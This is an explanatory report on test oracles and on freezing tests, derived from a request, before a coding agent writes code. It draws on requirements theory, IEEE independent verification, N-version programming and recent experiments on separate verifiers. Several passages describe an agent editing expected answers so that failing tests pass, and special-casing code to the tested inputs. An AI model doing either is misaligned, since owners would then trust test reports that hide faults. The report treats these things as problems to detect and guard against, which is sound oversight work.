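# Tests written from the request before a coding agent starts

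## Requests, tests and oracles

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and decides when a programming task is done. The owner of a project gives the agent a request, which is a written statement of what it should produce (called a specification when it is detailed), and gets back changed files and a message that the work is finished. The agent usually also writes tests, which are short programs that run the main program on chosen inputs and check the results. An agent that reports that its program passes tests it wrote itself has judged its own work. Alternatively, the tests can be written from the request before the agent starts, left unchanged after that, and run where the agent cannot edit them. How much this helps the owner depends on what a test can establish, which software engineers were debating decades before coding agents existed.

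### The agent's loop

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the typical cycle of a coding agent. The agent starts from a task description and the project's files (its repository). It breaks the task into steps, edits the code, writes and runs tests, and fixes whatever failed, repeating this until every check it can see passes. Then it reports that the change is ready. The test result that ends the loop, usually a row of green check marks, is also what the owner sees.

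Test results have taken on this role partly because they are convenient. A test suite runs in seconds or minutes, and nobody has to read any code to understand "all passed". The other reason is the volume of code that agents produce. Sion and April argue that people reviewing line by line cannot keep up with it, and that human control therefore has to shift from the code to the evidence about the code. That seems right, but such control depends heavily on where the evidence comes from. In the usual workflow the agent chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures and decides what to adjust. Some teams now practise "spec-driven development", in which a person writes a detailed specification before delegating the work. This gives the person more control over the start of the process but leaves the agent in charge of the checks at the end.

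### What a test contains

The running example is a small request: "Write split_bill(total_cents, people), which divides a bill as evenly as possible and returns each share in whole cents." For a bill of 1000 cents and three people, one correct output is 334, 333 and 333.

A test of this function needs an input, say 1000 and 3, and a way to judge what the function returns. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) likewise divides test creation into selecting the inputs and supplying the oracles that judge the result. Sion and April write a test as a pair (x, o), where x is an input or a sequence of interactions and o is the oracle. A test suite T is a finite set of such pairs, and a program P passes T when every o accepts what P does on the corresponding x.

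A test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output for a given input is right. The simplest kind is a stored answer, such as the list 334, 333, 333. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978), which covers when testing can prove a program correct and how often different testing strategies reveal errors. In a 1981 survey chapter, quoted by Michael Bolton on his testing site DevelopSense, Howden wrote that testing requires "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". His examples were tables, values calculated by hand, simulated results, and informal descriptions of the design or the requirements. The last example matters most here because a request to a coding agent is an informal description of requirements.

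The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting such a mechanism. A script can quickly generate ten thousand pairs of totals and head counts for split_bill, but somebody then has to supply the right shares for each pair. If a second script computes them, that script is another split_bill and may have mistakes of its own. Barr and colleagues observe that researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades, with real success, but that none of those advances addressed how to check the outputs against expected behaviour.

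They collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle comes from:

- 317 dealt with specified oracles, which judge behaviour against a formal specification.
- 245 dealt with derived oracles, which testers extract from other material, such as the documentation or an earlier version of the program.
- 76 dealt with implicit oracles, which catch faults that are obvious without any specification, such as a crash.
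- 56 dealt with situations in which no automatic oracle exists and the aim is to save human effort.

Most of these are of limited help to somebody who has just asked an agent for a new program, because there is rarely a formal specification and there is no earlier version to compare against. When an agent modifies existing software, the old behaviour can serve as an oracle for everything that should stay the same. Checking for crashes is worthwhile but would not catch a bill split into 500, 400 and 200. For a new program, the remaining sources are the request in ordinary language and the person who wrote it. Barr and colleagues call the human the final source of oracle information when automatic techniques fall short, since a person may know of expectations, norms and facts about the domain that nobody has written down. Writing tests from a request puts some of that knowledge into a form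 that a computer can run.

The oracle does not always have to contain the full answer. In *On Testing Nontestable Programs*, which Bolton also quotes, Elaine Weyuker pointed out that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of the cosine function, whose values lie between -1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 is wrong whatever the input. Similarly, three shares of 334 cents cannot be a correct division of 1000 cents because they add up to 1002, and a tester can see that before working out the correct shares.

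Bolton's more basic objection to Howden's definition is that it treats correctness as an absolute. He argues that an output is correct only relative to some model or principle, and that a product can compute the right value and still fail its user. He imagines a calculator that works out 2 + 2 properly but displays the 4 in white on a white background. A person trying the calculator would notice at once, but an automatic test that compares the computed value with 4 would pass, because nobody anticipated the problem and wrote a check for it. The formal definition in Barr and colleagues allows such checks, since it covers anything observable about a run, including execution time, database contents and power consumption, but somebody has to think of them beforehand. This limits any arrangement in which the tests are finished before the program exists, and it is a reason to have a person try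 out the result as well.

### What the owner wants, what the text demands, what the program does

If a program can be correct only relative to some standard, we have to decide which standard to use. There are at least two candidates, what the owner wants and what the request says. These can differ from each other, and the program can differ from either one.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the standard vocabulary for requirements in the 1990s, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarizes their definitions. A requirement is what the customer wants. A domain assumption states how the world is, with or without the software. A specification is also a wish, but one that programmers can implement directly to help satisfy the requirement. For Zave and Jackson, requirements concern only the world outside the computer. Looking back on the work, Zave writes that the environment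 is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates the distinction with a program that controls the lock on a zoo's coin-operated turnstile. The customer requires that nobody enter without paying and that anybody who has paid be able to enter. The program cannot implement the first requirement as it stands, because it cannot detect that a visitor has entered. It can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The developer therefore also needs facts about turnstiles. A visitor has to push the barrier before entering, the next visitor cannot push until the first is through, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these facts, a program that keeps the barrier locked whenever there have been as many pushes as coins will ensure that entries never exceed payments. That rule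 is a specification, and it refers to coins, pushes and locking but not to entering the zoo.

Sion and April write the relationship in two formulas, following Zave and Jackson. Let R be the requirement, S the specification, W the assumptions about the world and P the program. A correct development satisfies

S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S

where the symbol ⊨ means that whatever stands on the left guarantees what stands on the right. The second formula fails when the program has a bug. The first can fail while the program is flawless. If visitors to the zoo can climb over the barrier, the control program does everything that its specification demands and people still get in without paying.

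The same can happen with split_bill. The owner presumably wants a group of friends to settle up without an argument. The request expresses this goal in whole cents, which assumes that people can pay in single cents. In a country that has withdrawn its one-cent coin, friends paying in cash cannot hand over exactly 333 cents, however well the function works.

Tests derived from the request address only the second formula. Sion and April write that checking a program against its specification can close the gap between S and P, but that closing the gap between R and S requires a human to approve what the tests will check, and that errors in W tend to come to light only once the software is running. So if the tests are good and they all pass, the owner has grounds to believe that the program does what the request describes, but the tests don't show whether the request was right.

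The scheme is harder to apply to coding agents because people do not write requests in the disciplined way that Jackson and Zave recommend. "Make the checkout page less confusing" is a requirement in their sense, since it describes an effect on shoppers rather than any behaviour of the program. Somebody has to turn it into a specification before anyone can test it. When the owner sends it straight to an agent, the agent does this as it works, and any tests it writes then check the program against its own specification.

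### Two errors

In this report, a program is admissible if it satisfies the request under a reasonable reading. This definition takes the text of the request as the standard, which answers Bolton's question about what correctness is relative to. It also allows more than one right program. Two admissible programs may have entirely different code, and may even return different outputs for the same input if the wording allows it.

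A test suite can accept an inadmissible program or reject an admissible one. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, borrows terms from decision theory, calling the first error a miss and the second a false alarm. He concludes that an oracle is a tool that helps a tester decide but sometimes points to the wrong decision. Barr and colleagues treat the two errors formally by comparing an actual oracle D with a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle G, which always gives the right answer, on each piece of observed behaviour a. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning it never accepts wrong behaviour, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning it never rejects right behaviour. They add that an oracle cannot in general be both, and that nobody can know G outside trivial cases.

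These definitions concern one judgement at a time, and a suite can miss a fault even when every judgement in it is correct. Suppose the only test of split_bill uses 900 cents and three people and expects 300 each. A program that divides the total by the number of people and drops any remainder passes, because its answer for that input is correct. For 1000 cents it returns 333 three times, leaving one cent of the bill unpaid. The oracle judged correctly, but the suite contained no input that reveals the fault. Sion and April note that any finite suite samples a small part of the possible inputs, so the set of programs that pass is far larger than the set of programs that satisfy the specification.

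False alarms, by contrast, come from judgements that require something the request does not. For the turnstile, the zoo's customer deliberately did not require payments and entries to alternate, because a teacher with a school group will want to put in all the coins first. A tester who assumed that they must alternate might write a test that inserts two coins, lets one person through and checks that the barrier is locked. An admissible program fails this test because it still allows the second paid entry. A test that rejects an admissible program is a false oracle, and even a careful tester can write one by misreading the request.

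Each additional test can only shrink the set of programs that pass, so it may remove a miss or introduce a false alarm. It cannot fix a false alarm caused by an existing test, which somebody has to correct or delete. A miss leads the owner to use a faulty program in the belief that it works, while a false alarm gives an agent that is trying to satisfy the tests an incentive to break a correct program.

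### The order of work

The arrangement that the rest of the discussion concerns has five steps:

1. The owner writes the request. It has to name whatever the tests will call, as the split_bill request does when it gives the function's name and its two arguments. Otherwise nobody could write a working test before the program exists.
2. A person, or a model that does not share the agent's reading of the request, derives tests from the text: inputs, and an oracle for each.
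3. The owner, or somebody acting for the owner, freezes the tests. From here on the agent has no power to change them. Sion and April require the freeze to come before the verifier, their name for whoever does the checking, has seen the program; freezing before the agent starts satisfies that condition automatically, because there is no program to see.
4. The agent works through its usual loop. It may write and run as many tests of its own as it likes, and it reports when it considers the task complete.
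5. The owner's system copies the finished program out of the agent's workspace and runs the frozen tests on it there. The person who decides whether to accept the work receives this result alongside the agent's own report.

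## What makes a test independent of the agent's code

People tend to call a test "independent" when it has any one of four properties. The order of work set out above can provide all four, but each prevents a different problem:

1. The test comes from the request. Whoever wrote it worked out the expected result from the request's text and did not copy it from a program, mistakes included.
2. The test is complete before any code exists. Nobody can have fitted it to the program, knowingly or not.
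3. The agent cannot change the test, so it cannot turn a failure into a pass by weakening the check or deleting it.
4. The agent cannot see the test. Hiding it prevents special-casing, which means writing code that gives the expected answer only for the inputs that appear in the tests.

A test comes from the request if its oracle, the source of its expected answers, is the request, even if its inputs come from elsewhere. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 research records, lists the sources of inputs and answers separately because a model can invent the inputs while an existing program computes the answers. For example, a tester might pick 1000 cents and three people because the code of split_bill looks weak on remainders. The test still comes from the request if the tester works out the shares from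 the request.

Any of the four conditions can hold without the others. Suppose the agent has delivered the faulty split_bill from earlier, which returns 333 three times for 1000 cents. The owner rereads the request, works out 334, 333 and 333, and saves this test in the agent's working folder. The test comes from the request, but it is late and the agent can read and edit it. If the owner instead records the program's output, 333 three times, as the expected answer, the test is late and doesn't come from the request. It is then only safe from changes if the agent can read the file but not edit it, and only hidden if the agent can delete the file but not read it, which ordinary file permissions allow. A test is only early if, before the agent starts, the owner runs an old spreadsheet that rounds every share up and leaves its answers (334 three times) where the agent can read and edit them.

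The table applies the conditions to six common arrangements. In test-driven development, a programmer alternates between writing a test and writing the code that passes it. An owner uses acceptance tests to decide whether to take delivery. A merged patch is a change that a project has accepted into its code. An inferred specification is someone's description of what a program is supposed to do, worked out by reading the program.

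| Arrangement | From the request? | Complete before the code? | Safe from the agent's edits? | Hidden from the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests an agent writes after coding | Doubtful, since the agent has its own code in view | No | No | No |
| Test-driven development by one agent that may edit its tests | Yes, as the agent reads it | Each test precedes the code it covers, but later edits do not | No | No |
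| Acceptance tests the agent can read but not edit | Yes, if the owner works from the request | Usually | Yes | No |
| Hidden benchmark tests from a human's merged patch | Only in part | Before the agent's code, but not before the human's | Yes | Yes |
| Tests generated from existing code through an inferred specification | No | No | Depends on where the owner keeps them | Depends on where the owner keeps them |
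| Tests by a separate agent that sees only the request | Yes, as that agent reads it | Depends on when it works | Depends on where the owner keeps them | Depends on where the owner keeps them |

Having a second agent write the tests, a popular idea, settles little by itself, as the bottom row shows. The owner still has to decide when that agent works and where its tests go. Even the "yes" needs qualifying because, as Liang and colleagues point out, two agents with different roles may share a model, a context or a mistaken specification.

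### Test-driven development

People most easily confuse frozen tests with test-driven development, since both put the test first. Liang and colleagues describe the cycle of test-driven development, known as Red-Green-Refactor. The developer writes a test for missing behaviour and watches it fail (red), writes enough code to make it pass (green), and then improves the code's structure while checking that the tests still pass (refactor). For split_bill, the developer might start with a test for 900 cents and three people, write code that passes it, and only then write the test for 1000 cents.

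By the time the developer writes that later test, they have already written a program and know how it is divided into parts. They are also free to revise earlier tests, and often should, because in this practice tests are tools for thinking through a design. The owner uses frozen tests to decide whether to accept the result, so nobody should adjust them to suit the work in progress.

We usually trust that a human developer who changes a test halfway through had a reason. When an agent does so, the final "all passed" is hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues note that a pass after a test edit can mean that the agent improved the specification or weakened the obligation. An agent that changes the expected shares for 1000 cents from 334, 333 and 333 to 333 three times has followed the cycle up to that point, and its tests pass. Somebody has to compare the change with the request to find out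 which kind of edit it was.

Telling an agent to work test-first also doesn't guarantee that it will, or that doing so will help. In one experiment that the survey reports, an agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 31% of 100 tasks with or without instructions to follow test-driven development. With the instructions, the proportion of regression tests (tests of behaviour that should have stayed the same) that failed rose from 6.08% to 9.94%, although the number of tests the researchers could evaluate differed between the two conditions. With a second set of test-driven instructions, an agent passed four of 14 tasks instead of three, and with a third, an agent passed seven of ten instead of eight. These numbers are too small to condemn the practice, but an owner probably should not treat the label "test-driven" as evidence about the result.

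### Tests that come from a program instead of the request

The tests in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, look independent of the agent's code in almost every respect. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the tasks are built. Each task starts from an issue (a problem report) that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects, with a patch that came with tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and edits the code. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the agent's version, neither of which the agent sees. Tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it show whether the agent solved the problem. Tests that passed both before and after the fix show whether the agent broke anything else.

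Although the tests predate the agent's code and the agent can't see or change them, they can depend on choices that the issue never mentions, because they were added to the project with a particular solution. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its "copy" argument and asks whether they are missing something. The project's developers decided to retire the argument, so the hidden test requires a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will be removed) with their exact wording. They chose that wording in a discussion that the agent has no access to. An agent would fail if it made the argument work, or if it guessed the developers' decision but worded the warning differently. OpenAI calls the task nearly impossible.

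A test based on another solution is independent of the agent's code, but it does not come from the request. For example, the owner of split_bill might already have a colleague's version that responds to a bill for zero people with the message "Nobody to pay". If the owner tests the agent's version for those words, the agent has had no influence on the test, but a failure would show only that the two versions differ on a point the request leaves open.

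Not every test from a merged patch has this fault, which is why the table says "only in part". In a task from SymPy, an algebra library, the issue quotes an expression that makes a function crash, and the hidden test checks that same expression. Somebody who had only the request could have written that test, which is a useful check to apply to any test. The tests that guard existing behaviour mostly cover things the issue does not discuss, but they are still reasonable because the old program is a fair oracle for whatever should stay the same.

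Tests can also come from the program they are supposed to check. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026) describes "spec-driven test generation", which starts from existing code rather than from a request. An agent reads a source file and writes down, in structured ordinary language, what each function requires before it runs and guarantees afterwards. It then writes tests from this document. To avoid merely summarizing the code, the agent also looks at comments, documentation and the places where other code calls the function, which may show what the developers intended.

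The researchers tried this on 90 past bugs from Google's production systems. The agent worked from the repaired file and had no information about the bug or the repair. The researchers then put the bug back and ran the agent's tests. With five runs per bug, the tests caught 63.2% of the bugs, 9.8 percentage points more than tests an agent wrote directly from the code. The tests caught the bug in 54.9% of cases when the inferred specification covered the behaviour that the bug violated, and in 19.4% when it did not.

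This is good evidence for owners who trust their present code and want to notice if a later change damages it. It does not show whether the tests would have caught the same bugs if the agent had read the files before the repair. An agent that inferred a specification from the faulty split_bill might well write that every share equals the total divided by the number of people, rounded down, and the program would pass every test based on that sentence. The owner of a program that a coding agent has just delivered has no reason yet to trust the code, and tests derived from that code cannot provide one.

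### Does it matter when somebody wrote the test?

The phrase "test-first" emphasizes the condition about time, which is also the easiest to overrate. Two cases distinguish it from the other conditions.

Suppose the agent has finished split_bill, and the owner then gives only the request to a tester who has never seen the program. The test comes after the code, but the tester would have written the same test beforehand, because nothing the tester knows depends on the program.

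In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) compared tests that language models wrote with and without a faulty program in the conversation. They first had five models write programs for tasks from three public benchmarks. They kept programs that gave wrong outputs on some of a benchmark's own tests, but on no more than half of them, so that the faults were not too obvious. The models then wrote tests under two conditions. In one, the model continued a conversation where the faulty program appeared as its own earlier answer. In the other, a fresh session received only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one. The fresh sessions detected about 25% of the faults, and the continued conversations about 14%.

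The experiment varied whether the model could see the faulty program, which already existed in both conditions. The paper presents this as a comparison between testing before coding and testing after it, but the results support hiding the code from the model that writes the tests. They can't show whether writing the tests before the code exists would add any benefit.

In the same study, tests written from the description alone in many cases reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code in view, yet they detected more faults. The tests written with the code in view seem to have run the right inputs but expected the wrong results. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect this too, though they did not check the expected results directly. In a related comparison, models that saw the code did not do significantly better when they also had the task description. The table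 therefore marks an agent's later tests as doubtful even though the agent has the request in its context.

In the opposite case, a single agent writes its tests first. It takes "as evenly as possible" to mean that everybody pays the same amount, so it writes a test that expects three shares of 333 for 1000 cents, and then a program that drops the remainder. The faulty program would pass even if the owner froze the test before any code existed. The code didn't influence the test, but the agent based both on the same misreading of the request. Hiding the test file afterwards wouldn't help, because the agent remembers the test.

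Writing a test before the program exists prevents the program from shaping the test, which is one way the two can come to agree wrongly. A blind tester, who sees nothing the agent has produced, prevents this too, even after the code is written. With either method, the test and the program can still rest on the same misreading of the request, and only a second reader of the request has a chance of exposing that. On this view, writing the test first matters to a single test's independence only because it guarantees that the program didn't influence the test. This is easy to verify because anybody can check a date, whereas an owner who relies on a blind tester has to be sure that no error message, file name or summary from the agent reached the tester.

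Writing a test before the agent starts may also reveal something the request leaves undecided, while the request is still easy to reword. An owner who waits until they have watched the program run for a while may start to regard whatever it does as what they wanted.

Tests written before the code can still miss serious faults. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had agents turn the manuals of ten Linux utilities into feature checklists and test suites before any coding began. The agents' version of make, a utility that builds software from source code, passed every test the agents had written, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Their version of less, a program for viewing text, passed 1217 of its 1221 tests even though it accepted eleven options and then ignored them. Some tests had checked only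 that the program accepted an option. The researchers found the gaps in make by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and repairing them took about another week. They considered these builds a much stronger check than tests from the same manual that had guided the coding.

A tester who works before the program exists also cannot target its particular weak spots. Sion and April therefore add a second phase. Once the early tests are frozen, the verifier may read the program and write more tests, but may not change the early ones. Only the later tests run the risk that Konstantinou and colleagues measured, which is a practical reason to keep the two sets apart.

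### Independence of the tester

All four conditions describe the test, and a shared misreading can survive every one of them, so it matters who the tester is. Engineers of critical software worked on this long before coding agents existed, under the name independent verification and validation. In its standard 1012, IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional association, defines independence by three parameters:

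- Technical independence means that people who did not develop the software do the checking and form their own understanding of the problem. The standard calls this a "fresh viewpoint" and values it for catching subtle errors that people close to the solution overlook.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organization does the checking. It decides what to test, how and when, and it reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
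- Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organization controls the budget for checking, so that nobody can cut the work short by diverting the money.

These definitions are from the 2004 edition; IEEE (2025) published the current one in August 2025.

This kind of independence comes in degrees. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written for the Space Shuttle programme, gives the US Navy's Trident submarines as an example of the strictest form, in which one naval laboratory developed the software and another verified it. The least independent form is the "embedded" team, which works alongside the developers, uses their checklists and reports to the same level of management. The National Academies write that it "can only barely be thought of as independent" and risks approving the group's mistakes without noticing.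 However, the Air Force had found that the further a verification team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them.

None of the three parameters concerns whether the tests are written before the code. In the standard's task lists, the verifiers plan the acceptance tests during the requirements phase, design them during the design phase, and write the test cases during implementation. The older practice started from the requirements, but it relied on separate people rather than on a test suite finished before the code.

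Sion and April apply the three parameters to agents. Technical independence means that the verifier does not share the coding agent's context (its conversation, reasoning or files), and it may run on a different model. Managerial independence concerns orchestration, the software that starts agents and passes work between them. The coding agent's loop must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with independence of incentive, which means that the verifier's objective must not depend on the coding agent's success, as it would if the verifier were rewarded when all the checks pass.

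By this standard, many arrangements with several agents are less independent than they look. If a coding agent calls a helper to write tests, tells it what to test and decides when it has done enough, the helper is in nearly the same position as the embedded team, even if it has a fresh context. The older concern about funding may also still matter, alongside incentives. If coding and checking share one allowance of tokens or computing time, a long struggle with the code can leave too little for the tests, unless they were written beforehand.

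The fresh viewpoint is the hardest part to carry over. IEEE's standard lets verifiers share tools such as compilers with the developers when separate ones would cost too much, provided that they test the shared tools for errors that could mask faults in the software. A language model that writes both the code and the tests is also a shared tool, but it supplies the understanding of the problem, which technical independence is supposed to keep separate. Using a different model may not solve this. In Sion and April's experiment, a fresh context improved detection, but the one verifier they tried from another provider added nothing.

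## Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

When an agent reports that its program passes the tests it wrote, the owner learns that the program and the tests agree. They should agree if both are right, but they can also agree when the program is wrong or the tests hardly examine it. This can happen in three separate ways.

The code and the tests may rest on the same mistaken reading of the request. The faulty split_bill uses integer division, which drops the remainder. If the agent calculates its expected shares the same way, it also gets three shares of 333 from 1000 cents, so the test passes even though a cent of the bill is lost. More tests would not help, because the agent would drop the remainder from every expected answer. Sion and April write Ŝ for the agent's interpretation of the specification S. The agent derives both the program and the tests from Ŝ, so if Ŝ differs from S,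 the program can pass the tests while both conflict with S.

An agent also tests only the cases it thought of, which matters even if it has read the request correctly. It might handle the leftover cent properly when splitting a bill but test only 900 cents among three people, which divides evenly. That test provides no evidence about remainders and would still pass if somebody later broke that part of the code. If the agent never considered a bill of two cents for three people while coding, it probably won't consider it while testing either.

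Finally, an agent that is allowed to revise its tests can make a failing test pass by changing the expected answer instead of fixing the program. This is not necessarily an attempt to cheat, since tests are sometimes wrong.

So an agent's passing tests can be very weak evidence that its code is correct. How often this is the case depends on how often agents misread requests, overlook cases and adjust their tests, and on whether anyone else would do better.

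### How much a separate reader could help

Some invented figures show what is at stake with misreadings. Suppose that an agent misreads the request in 10% of tasks, that each request can be misread in only one way, and that tests expose any misreading they do not share. The proportion of tasks in which a wrong program passes is then

P(code misreads) × P(tests make the same mistake, given that the code misreads).

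If an agent misreads the request in 10% of tasks and writes the tests from the same reading, the tests miss all of those misreadings. If a separate reader writes the tests and makes the same mistake in half of those cases, the tests miss misreadings in 5% of tasks. If that reader's errors are statistically independent of the agent's and also occur in 10% of tasks, the tests miss misreadings in 1% of tasks.

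The table adds two consequences, assuming that the separate reader misreads 10% of requests overall in both cases.

| Who writes the tests (invented figures) | Wrong program passes | Correct program fails | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, from the same reading | 10% of tasks | 0% | 10% |
| A separate reader who shares half of the agent's mistakes | 5% | 5% | 5.6% |
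| A statistically independent reader | 1% | 9% | 1.2% |

Before any tests ran, there was a 10% chance that the agent had misread the request, and that chance is still 10% after the agent's own tests pass. Those tests may well have caught typing errors and crashes, but they don't show whether the agent understood the request.

The table also shows a drawback of independence. The less the tester's mistakes overlap with the agent's, the more often a correct program fails because the tester misread the request. Someone then has to reread the request and decide who was right. This adds work, but only on tasks where the tester and the agent read the request differently.

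### Why full independence is unlikely

An owner who knows that the agent and the tester each misread one request in ten can multiply the two rates, and expect a miss in one task out of a hundred, only if the misreadings are independent. Proponents of N-version programming, a method for making critical software more reliable, relied on the same multiplication. In this method, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote among their outputs decides the result. This works very well if the versions fail independently. Some proponents also suggested using two versions to test each other, by running both on a great many inputs and assuming that an output is right whenever they agree. Each program then serves as the oracle for the other, so a mistake that both contain goes unnoticed, as in the split_bill example.

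In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the 241 values each version computed per input with those from another program that they had good reason to trust.

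Of the students' 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs.

Programmers who worked separately still made the same mistakes. According to the preliminary analysis, about half of all the faults appeared in more than one program, and each of these shared faults involved programs from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task prescribed. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight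 and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already cleaned up after an earlier experiment. One explanation they offer is that some parts of any problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper covers a single problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and it concludes only that the reliability of N-version programming may fall short of the theory, not that the method never works. Its numbers also may not carry over directly to testing, because two programs that fail on the same input may have got different parts of it wrong. A tester whose expected answer is wrong in a different way from the program's output would still notice a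 disagreement.

Coding agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that runs through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This mistake appeared across vendors and programming languages. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

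Using several programs still reduced failures. A majority vote among three averaged 131 failures per million inputs, against 387 for a single program. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, and compared the reliability that majority voting added with what it would have added if failures were independent. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the gain expected from independent failures, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. The researchers mention ambiguous specifications as one cause of the 1986 result. Knight and Leveson explicitly denied this, and the 2026 data support their denial, because the contest problems had precise statements and a single correct behaviour, yet the programs still failed together.

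These studies compare programs with other programs, so they do not measure how often a tester misreads a request the same way an agent does. But they suggest that an owner should expect a result closer to the middle row of the table than the bottom one.

### Sion and April's experiment

Sion and April tested whether a separate reader writes better tests than the agent that wrote the program. They used three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements, a reference implementation, a few visible tests, a larger hidden suite and a set of seeded faults. Each of the 46 faults is a single small edit that deliberately breaks the reference implementation in a way the visible tests miss and the hidden tests catch. The researchers wrote the first service, which handles documents and payments (14 faults). To avoid relying only on their own design, they had two models that were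 not otherwise part of the study write the other two, which handle room booking (17 faults) and equipment loans (15 faults). They dropped a further service because the model writing it could not make it consistent.

In each run the builder, which was Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to make everything pass. Verifiers with a fresh context then wrote further tests under four conditions:

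- In the specification-only condition, the verifier received the specification and the name of the class to test.
- In the code-in-view condition, it received the specification and the builder's program. It then saw up to six small alterations of the program that its tests had failed to notice, and could add tests to catch them.
- In the combined condition, it wrote tests from the specification, could no longer change them, and then added more with the code in view.
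- In the other-provider condition, GPT-5.5 did the combined work in place of the builder's model.

The researchers ran each service five times, for 15 runs in total. They scored each set of tests by how many seeded faults it detected. Tests that failed on the reference implementation did not count, so a set could not score well by rejecting everything.

| Source of the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Mean of the services | Genuine false oracles |
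|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% of tests |
| Verifier, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Verifier, code in view | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Verifier, combined | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| Other provider, combined | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% |

Before the main runs, Sion and April registered two hypotheses, one of which was that the combined verifier would detect more faults than the builder's own tests. The verifier had the higher detection rate on 11 faults and the builder on one, and they tied on 34 (p = 0.006 after correction). The result does not depend only on faults the researchers designed. On the two services written by other models, the verifier did better on seven faults and the builder on none, but all seven were in room booking. On equipment loans, the builder and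 every verifier running on its model caught the same 14 of 15 faults every time.

The faults that made the difference tied data to a login session instead of a user. The documents service uses idempotency keys, which are labels that let a customer retry a payment without paying twice, and the specification ties each key to a user. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested a retry after the same user logged in again. One seeded fault tied the keys to the session, and another did the same to the bookmarks that mark a user's place in a long list. In five runs with each fault, the builder's tests never caught either one, while the combined verifier caught them in six of the ten runs.

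The other registered hypothesis was that the choice of provider would make a difference, with no prediction about which would do better. The verifier running on the builder's own model did better on 13 faults, and the other provider's verifier did better on none. This doesn't show that model diversity is useless, because the study tested only one model from each provider and so cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using one that is worse at this task. The other provider's verifier also used fewer tokens, with a median of about 70,000 per run against 126,000, so it may have done worse because it was less thorough, even if it shared few of the builder's blind spots.

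#### Wrong tests and blocked programs

A problem with the test harness, the software that ran the tests, complicates these results. Programmers often write one test function and supply a list of inputs for it, which Python's pytest tool calls parametrizing. The harness called every such function without input, so each one crashed on every program, including the reference program. These crashes accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers first counted as invalid. An objection from the builder, which had received the crashes as reports of bugs in its program, revealed the problem.

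The defect barely affects the main conclusion, since the missing tests could only have helped the verifiers. When the researchers ran the same tests properly, the builder's tests still caught 196 of the 230 combinations of fault and run. The count rose to 216 for the specification-only verifier and 219 for the code-in-view verifier, so the two verifiers hardly differed.

The harness defect matters much more when tests decide whether to accept a program. Every final program was correct, so a rule that rejects a program if any test fails should have rejected none. The combined verifier's tests rejected 14 of 15 correct programs with the broken harness and 8 after the repair. The specification-only tests went from 13 rejections to 6, the code-in-view tests from 11 to 6, and the other provider's tests from 4 to 0.

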